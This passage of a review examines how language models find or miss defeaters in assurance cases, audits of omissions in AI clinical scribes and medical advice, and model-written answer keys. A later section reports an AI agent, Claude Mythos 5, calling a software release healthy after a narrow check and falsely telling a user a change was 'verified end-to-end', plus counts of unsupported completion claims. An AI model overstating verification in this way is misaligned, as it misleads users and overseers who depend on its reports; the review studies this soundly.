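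Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues tested a structured search in a follow-up, *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*. They gave the model nine fragments of assurance cases, eight from the collider and one from air traffic control, without their 20 known defeaters. The prompt told it to go through each element step by step and name anything that could defeat that element. Some versions of the prompt also contained a worked example, background information about the system, or both. The researchers measured how closely the model's answers resembled the known defeaters, with 1 meaning identical. Two experts also rated how reasonable the answers were, from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

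| What the prompt added | Similar wording | Similar meaning | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 4.72 |
| An example | 0.56 | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| Background | 0.39 | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| An example and background | 0.49 | 0.60 | 3.89 |

With only an example, GPT-4 Turbo produced defeaters that the experts found moderately reasonable. With neither an example nor background, it produced defeaters that were just as similar to the known ones, but the experts considered most of them unreasonable. Similarity is evidently a poor guide to whether a defeater makes sense, but it remains in use because a program can calculate it. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, also score models' counterarguments by their similarity to a reference text, though they acknowledge the limitations. The averages for GPT-4 Turbo also don't show how many of the 20 known defeaters it found.

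Gohar and colleagues came closer to counting how many defeaters a search finds. They tested their method, CoDefeater (2024), on two systems and reported that language models found known defeaters as well as feasible ones nobody had foreseen. The slides for a NASA review, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), appear to describe the same trial. A model suggested defeaters for 58 propositions in the collider's argument, and people judged whether its suggestions matched the known defeaters completely, partly or not at all. The model completely identified more than half of the known defeaters.

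Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, instead asked the developers of two assurance cases to judge the model's suggestions. One case was for the collider and the other for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The developers confirmed about 43 (25%) of the 171 generated defeaters as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), who reused the data in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, report that different prompts supplied background information, asked for generic doubts or asked for challenges specific to the context.

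In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, a talk about the same project, Viger (2025) adds that about 5% of the defeaters were beyond repair, for instance because they were incoherent. About 52% were concrete about what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. The talk also covers a study in which eight practitioners used the tool to help develop assurance cases. They added about 32% of its suggestions to their cases, and found it especially useful as a check after their own first pass. About 23% of the defeaters came only from the people and about 30% only from the model.

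The developers' verdict is a better test than similarity because developers can give credit for a good defeater that nobody had thought of before. However, it measures only the quality of the defeaters the model suggested, so a model could get a perfect score while missing the most important one.

### NASA's objections

The NASA slides also question the validity of the tests, identifying six studies that checked whether language models could replicate arguments or defeaters written by people. One reason for doubt is that the engineers' list is itself incomplete. A model gets no credit for finding a danger the engineers overlooked, which is the main purpose of a search, but gets full credit for finding an obvious one they listed. For example, the collider's second defeater, that the transmission is too slow, does little more than deny the claim that it will be fast enough. Shahandashti and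 colleagues acknowledge that the answers may also have been in GPT-4 Turbo's training data, because the collider's case was public before the training cutoff.

Other researchers had found that a model did not produce the "right number" of defeaters. The slides question what that number could be. If nobody knows how many ways an argument can fail, researchers have no total to compare with the number of defeaters the model lists.

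Rohlinger and colleagues summarise a further objection that Graydon made in 2025. Studies in this field have redefined defeaters as hazards or failure conditions, which differ from logical flaws, so a generic search for defeaters may be no substitute for safety analysis. A power failure, for example, is a hazard, and engineers already have ways to trace hazards through a particular machine's design. An example of a logical flaw is using tests done only in daylight to argue that a car is safe at night.

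This distinction matters less to someone reading a justification than to an engineer, because either could overturn the conclusion. The practical point still applies, though, since a model that lists everything that can go wrong with any antibiotic is a poor substitute for a pharmacist who knows how the particular drug works and takes the patient's history.

Viger's position partly answers these objections. He presents the model as supporting engineers rather than replacing them, and its defeaters as questions for them to review, not conclusions. If the model invents a problem, it causes false doubt and excessive caution, which he does not consider a safety concern.

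That is plausible while a car is still in development, but excessive caution can be dangerous in a hospital if it delays an antibiotic the patient urgently needs. The reply also covers only the defeaters that the model suggests. If the model produces a long, impressive list that omits the allergy, a doctor who works through it may gain false confidence.

### Naming a defeater and weighing it

Rohlinger and colleagues tried to automate the review of the defeaters from the 2024 trial. Two reviewers had given each defeater three marks, one each for stating what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. A 0 meant that the statement was missing or unacceptable, a 1 that it was generic, and a 2 that it was specific and reasonable. One defeater was that the cruise control depended on a radar and machine-learning system whose inner workings nobody had analysed. It got 1 for "what", 0 for "where"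 and 2 for "why".

The reviewers often disagreed. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it lies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The reviewers gave the same mark to the "why" of the cruise-control defeaters in 42 of 75 cases (56%), when chance alone would produce 57%. Kappa can understate agreement when most marks are the same, as they were here, but the figures still suggest that experts lack a common standard for a good explanation.

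The researchers then trained classifiers mainly on defeaters that the reviewers had agreed about, tested them mainly on the others, and reported an average F1 score of 0.84. This score overstates performance, because the figures are consistent with a measure that counts a mark as correct if it matches either reviewer. When one reviewer gives a 1 and the other a 2, both marks count as correct. Against each reviewer separately, the same classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69. A simpler classifier scored 0.88 for the cruise-control "why", but a program that gave every defeater a 2 would get exactly the same results.

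Even perfect agreement on these marks would not show that a defeater matters. "The patient is allergic to this drug, which makes the recommendation unsafe" could earn full marks even if the patient has no allergy. A true but trivial drawback could too, if the writer explained it well. To weigh a defeater, the doctor needs to know how probable it is and how much it would lower the odds that the drug is suitable.

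*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could determine which arguments prevail when given every premise, rule and preference needed to decide. Its 1,440 artificial problems extend Dung's frameworks by showing how each argument is built, and a program computes the correct result. The models came from five families, including Gemini and DeepSeek, but not Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models.

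Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 82.4% of the problems completely correct. But it got only 57.5% completely correct on defeat diagnosis, in which a model has to find where the support for a rejected claim fails and which defeaters are responsible. With partial credit, it averaged 93.6% on that task, so it usually got most of the answer right. A mostly correct answer can still omit an important defeater, such as an allergy.

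Accuracy also varied with the rule for comparing the strength of arguments. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 93% of the problems in which an argument's last step determines its strength, and 72% of those in which its weakest part does. The two sets of problems differed in other ways, so the rule may not explain the whole gap.

Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on fresh problems. Its success on tasks such as constructing an attack that overrules a claim rose from 24% to 80%. On tasks such as working out which claims stand, it rose only from 16% to 27%. So a model can become much better at producing effective objections without becoming much better at judging which claims survive them. On another benchmark, the model almost never revised an earlier conclusion when new evidence required it, before or after training.

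A doctor's problem is harder than ArgGYM's in one respect. ArgGYM supplies the preferences between arguments, but a doctor has no given rule for deciding whether an old rash outweighs a favourable laboratory report.

### When a search can stop

*Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* points out that eliminative argumentation does not guarantee that engineers will identify every relevant defeater. Each answer to a defeater can have its own defeaters, so the search has no natural end.

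The notation at least records where people stopped. They can mark a defeater "assumed OK" if they think its answer is obvious, and a later reader can disagree. They can mark a step of reasoning "is OK" only if it is deductively certain, which rules out undercutting defeaters. Any defeater they could not answer stays in the case as a residual risk.

The formula for silence also applies to a search that finds nothing. If 20% of recommendations have a defeater and a search detects half of them, finding nothing lowers the risk of a defeater from 20% to 11%. Half is roughly the share of known defeaters that the model matched in the collider trial. A second search of the same quality would lower the risk to 6% if its failures were independent of those in the first. If every search missed the same defeaters, the risk would stay at 11% regardless of the number of searches.

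Replication checks are useful here despite NASA's doubts, because they roughly estimate the success rate. They are likely to overestimate it, since known defeaters are probably easier to think of than the ones people have missed.

The overlap between two searches can be used to estimate how many defeaters both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose engineers find 70 defeaters and a model finds 77, with 47 in common. The model found 67% of the engineers' defeaters (47/70). If it also found 67% of all defeaters, there are about 115. The two searches together found 100, so about 15 remain. But if engineers and models tend to overlook the same things, more than 15 remain. The counts in this example would fit Viger's user study if his percentages are shares of all the defeaters found.

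Generating more candidate defeaters means spending more time checking them. If developers accept a quarter of the suggestions, they review four for every one they keep. That is a reasonable amount of work when the system is a particle accelerator, but too much for a doctor with a few minutes for each patient.

Checks also produce false alarms. Suppose a doctor checks 50 candidates, none of them true, and each check has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting a problem. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Positive results are least reliable for implausible candidates. If a candidate has one chance in 1,000 of being true, and the check detects 90% of real problems, a positive result is only 4% likely to be right.

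It makes sense to begin with candidate defeaters that are fairly likely, would do serious harm and are quick to check. Asking about allergies takes a minute and could save the patient's life. Testing for a rare enzyme deficiency might take two days, and if the infection is severe, that delay could be more dangerous than the small chance that the patient has the deficiency. The doctor can reasonably skip that test if she records that it wasn't done, so that a colleague who sees an unexpected reaction knows what to look for.

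## Records of omissions in deployed systems

The record of omissions in a deployed system contains only those that somebody noticed, whereas researchers who plant an omission know it is there. The best records concern AI-written clinical notes, because auditors can compare a note with the conversation it describes.

### Three commercial scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and looked for errors in the resulting 565 notes. This is the census that supplied the commercial notes for their tests of model judges. No real patients took part. Actors played the patients in 57 of the consultations, and the rest were simulations or scripts, 40 of them by the researchers. Models did nearly all of the counting:

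1. Claude Opus 5 goes through every note twelve times, looking for a particular kind of error in eleven of the passes and for anything else in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The same model discards those it considers unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each try to refute every remaining candidate, under orders to reject it if rejection is at all defensible. GPT-5.4 settles disagreements.

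The panel upheld 618 findings in 177 of the notes (31.3%). Some are repeats, and the researchers estimate about 265 distinct errors. Omissions made up only 23.1% of the findings and appeared in 15.4% of the notes. Most of the other findings were additions or alterations, such as physical examination results in a note about a telephone call.

The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. In one case, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note included a prescription and omitted the patient's allergy status.

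The true number of errors is probably higher, because nobody reviewed the 7,780 candidates that the second step discarded, and no later step could recover an error that Claude Opus 5 had missed. Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing the panel's verdicts. One, a co-author, agreed with 20 of 21, and the other, who had no part in the study, agreed with all 12. But they also accepted all 13 rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in. Either the panel rejects many real errors, or clinicians tend to accept whatever a checker shows them.

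The census also doesn't show whether scribes do worse than doctors, since no clinician wrote notes on the same consultations. The clinicians' notes that the team audited for its other study had errors too.

### From a gap in a note to an omitted defeater

A clinical note is mostly a record of what happened, not an argument for a conclusion, so an allergy missing from it becomes an omitted defeater only when somebody relies on the note to choose a treatment.

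Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, tested five scribes on recordings of simulated consultations. One patient was pregnant and reported an allergy to aspirin, which two of the five notes left out. Doctors often prescribe low-dose aspirin in pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. If another doctor later gave a model one of those two notes and asked whether the patient should take aspirin, the model might recommend it and give only true reasons, and the allergy would be an omitted defeater.

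The allergy is a missed defeater for the second model because the note never mentioned it, although it was in the recording the scribe worked from. A checker could find the allergy only by going back to the recording, searching older records or asking the patient. Many practices keep allergies in a separate part of the patient's record, which may prevent the harm. The scribes in the census had no access to patient records, so the census cannot show how often it does.

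Many facts omitted from notes would not be defeaters. One scribe repeatedly left out the doctor's stated diagnosis but kept the advice that followed from it, which removes a reason for the treatment, not an objection to it. If the patient in the census example had answered that she had no allergies, the note left out a fact that supported the prescription. Fox and colleagues graded 617 errors in their census and rated 476 as critical, meaning that they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. But that grade covers missing reasons for a treatment as well as missing objections to it.

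Counts of omissions can also miss defeaters that a system replaced with false statements. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a video-enabled scribe recorded a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known". The researchers classed this as a commission because the statement was false. It could mislead the next doctor more than an omission would, because a blank might prompt her to ask about allergies.

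### Audits in which most errors are omissions

Three earlier audits, in which people did the counting, found far larger shares of omissions than the census.

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned 11 real consultations into scripts. Researchers and medical residents (doctors in specialist training) read these aloud to two commercial AI scribes. The residents then reviewed the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors in 31 of them. This study is separate from the one in which physicians reviewed replies with planted errors.

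Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, tested a general chatbot rather than a commercial scribe. They gave ChatGPT-4 the transcripts of 14 simulated consultations, three times each, and compared the notes with a list of what each should contain. The notes had an average of 23.6 errors per consultation. In a pneumonia case, ChatGPT-4 omitted the recommendation to admit the patient to hospital.

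Anderson and colleagues used lists from that earlier work to grade their five scribes. On average, 26.3% of the listed items were missing or wrong. Of the 13 errors that could have caused severe harm or death, nine involved omissions.

| Audit | What wrote the notes | Who looked for errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | Two raters with a list of expected contents | 86.3% |
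| Biro and colleagues, product A | A commercial scribe | Residents | 83% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Five scribes | Graders with a list of expected contents | 76.3% |
| Biro and colleagues, product B | A commercial scribe | Residents | 54% |
| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes | Models | 23.1% |

The three earlier audits are less independent than they look. The audits in the first and third rows share two researchers as well as their lists, and two members of Biro's team also worked on the audit in the third row.

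Anderson and colleagues also found that the scribes mostly failed on different items. All five omitted or got wrong only 4.3% of items, while 59.9% were right in some notes but not in others. Comparing notes from two products might therefore expose many omissions, though someone would still have to check which note was right.

### Why the counts differ so much

Some of the spread reflects real differences between products. The same residents reviewed both scribes in Biro's audit, and the shares of omissions still differed by 29 percentage points.

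Grading against a list of expected contents probably also raises the share of errors recorded as omissions. The grader can mark every absent item as an error, however minor, but an invented fact is not on the list, so the grader has to notice it in the note.

The census panel's review lowered omissions' share of the findings. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but must judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. If the reviewer must reject any candidate that can defensibly be rejected, few omissions will be upheld. The panel upheld 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabrications but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. If it had upheld both at the higher rate, omissions would have made up about 44% of the findings instead of 23.1%.

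Fox and colleagues had a model re-examine 40 of the rejected omissions. The panel had rejected 26 of these because the fact was unimportant or did not need to be in the note, and 10 because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, though perhaps not where a doctor would look.

The researchers also measured how much the strictness of the review affects the results. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes, with their 1,295 candidates, again under a lenient instruction to uphold any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. They could compare these verdicts with the stored verdicts from the original panel.

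| Reviewer | Candidates upheld | Notes with an error | Omissions among errors upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

The same notes can therefore support the claim that just over a quarter contain an error or the claim that nearly all do. The instruction affected the share of omissions much less than the number of errors. That share changed more when a different model applied the same instruction.

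Most audits report omissions as a share of errors, but *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, which describes a pilot in real clinics, reports them as a share of notes. In 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians reported accidental omissions in 18% of the evaluated notes, close to the census figure of 15.4%. The agreement is weak evidence for either number, because the 18% came from physicians judging notes of their own consultations and the 15.4% came from a panel of models.

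### Medical advice on test cases

Medical advice recommends a decision directly, whereas a clinical note only informs a later one. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested the advice of 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases involved an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of these errors were omissions.

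The advice was for test cases and never reached a patient. The researchers built 100 cases, with ten variants of each, from real questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, altering details to protect the patients. For every case they listed possible actions, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated how much good or harm each action would do. An omission counted as severe only if all three agreed that leaving the action out could cause severe harm.

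A model did the grading, and its grades matched physicians' grades about as well as physicians' grades matched one another. But Wu and colleagues describe the model as very strict, because it often marked an action as missing when the answer implied the action without stating it. They also say the rates describe this selection of cases and do not estimate how often harm occurs in practice.

For comparison, the study also scored a response that recommended nothing. That response had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the systems.

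The omissions here are missing actions, whereas an omitted defeater is a missing fact or argument. If a model recommends a painkiller for a headache but not the urgent scan that the patient needs, the plan is incomplete, but the painkiller may still be a good idea. The 80% figure therefore shows that models leave important things out of their advice, but not how often the missing item would overturn a recommendation they made.

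Readers of a model's answer can also introduce omissions. In the same project, 101 physicians wrote plans for some of the cases, with and without help from GPT-5.4. The help improved their plans, but they often left out good recommendations the model had given them. If they had included all of the model's recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than either their own answers or the model's.

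### An agent's reports on its own work

Records from AI agents are harder to compare, because each agent does a different job. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes five examples of Mythos 5 falling short of human researchers. The first is titled "Claude reported a production release as healthy without sufficient verification".

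According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, the model was monitoring software that had just gone into use at Anthropic. After six minutes it reported that everything was healthy, with no sign of errors, but it had checked for only one type of error.

The model argued, in effect, that the release was healthy because it saw no errors. The narrowness of its check was an undercutting defeater, since it removed most of the reason to believe this. The model's own record of its actions showed how narrow the check was, so this defeater was withheld rather than missed. The errors it never looked for were rebutting defeaters, which it did miss. About a million requests were affected, while the model's first estimates were between 37,000 and 54,000.

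The model then named the release as the cause of an alert that had gone off three and a half minutes before the release began. The times were in the data, and comparing them would have ruled out the release as the cause. When the user questioned the link, the model acknowledged that its prose "kept compressing away the load-bearing detail".

The card's second example is titled "Claude says it tested work end to end, when it had not". According to the commentary, Mythos 5 changed a workflow for reporting revenue and ran four checks, none of which involved running the workflow. It then told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". The user immediately ran the workflow, and it failed. The phrase "end-to-end" made the model's report false. If the model had instead listed its four checks and concluded that the workflow would probably work, every statement could have been true, and the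 only fault would have been an omission.

Anthropic's examples illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is. The commentary also reports counts from 886 sessions in which Anthropic's staff used a nearly finished version of the model. Claude screened the sessions, and people sorted the problems it found into six groups. In 41 instances the model had stated a guess as fact, and in 16 it had claimed that work was done or verified when it was not. None of the groups was for omissions, so an omission would probably be counted only if it also led to an unsupported claim, as it did in both of Anthropic's examples.

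### Answer keys in production

Besides their proof and planted-error tests on answer keys, Chen and colleagues report data on 43,227 scored items from a deployed system. When a model-written key was wrong, it omitted a correct answer about ten times as often as it included a wrong one.

A model also made those judgments, and its errors could distort the ratio in either direction. A judge with GPT-5.1's detection rates in the planted-error tests (94% for wrong entries and 64% for missing ones) would record a ratio of 10 to 1 when the true ratio was nearly 15 to 1. But a judge that tended, like GPT-5.1, to add to complete keys would record omissions that did not exist. Chen and colleagues classify the field data as observational, which is weaker evidence than their tests with known answers.

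Besides causing answers to be marked wrongly, the omissions can make models trained with the keys less accurate. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models by rewarding answers according to model-written keys. These models were 1.9 percentage points less accurate than models trained with complete keys. On a vocabulary task the difference was 18.5 points, though the dictionary used as the standard was itself incomplete.

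### Omissions that nobody noticed

All of these records are biased because they exclude omissions that nobody noticed. Biro and colleagues explain why this affects omissions more than other errors. A clinician reading her notes can recognise a false statement, but to notice an omission she has to recall what is missing, which is harder if she has seen several more patients before reviewing the notes.

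Suppose a set of notes contains 80 omissions and 20 false statements, and reviewers notice 30% of the omissions and 80% of the false statements. They will record 24 omissions and 16 false statements, so omissions will make up 60% of the recorded errors but 80% of the actual errors. The other 56 omissions will go unrecorded. If the number of recorded omissions fell the next year, the scribe might have improved, or the reviewers might have become less attentive.

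Comparing each note with a transcript avoids relying on memory, but the transcript can be incomplete too. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which interpreters made nine omissions. Six of these carried over into one scribe's notes and seven into the other's. If a transcript contains only the interpreter's version, a note can match it and still omit something the patient said. And if the doctor never asks about allergies, they will be missing from both the transcript and the note, so comparing the two won't reveal the gap. These audits therefore provide little evidence about missed defeaters.

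Incident reports depend even more on luck. The user discovered the problem with Mythos 5's claim about the workflow because they ran the workflow straight away and it failed. If it had run without an error message but left out some of the revenue, the problem might have gone unnoticed for months.

A hospital could estimate how much its reviewers overlook by planting known omissions among the real notes, with a safeguard to restore the missing facts before anyone relied on the notes. If reviewers caught 30% of the planted omissions, the hospital could estimate that the 24 real ones they recorded came from a total of about 80. The estimate would be too low if the planted omissions were easier to notice than the real ones. Fox and colleagues propose a related study to test how often clinicians catch the errors in the team's census before signing a note.
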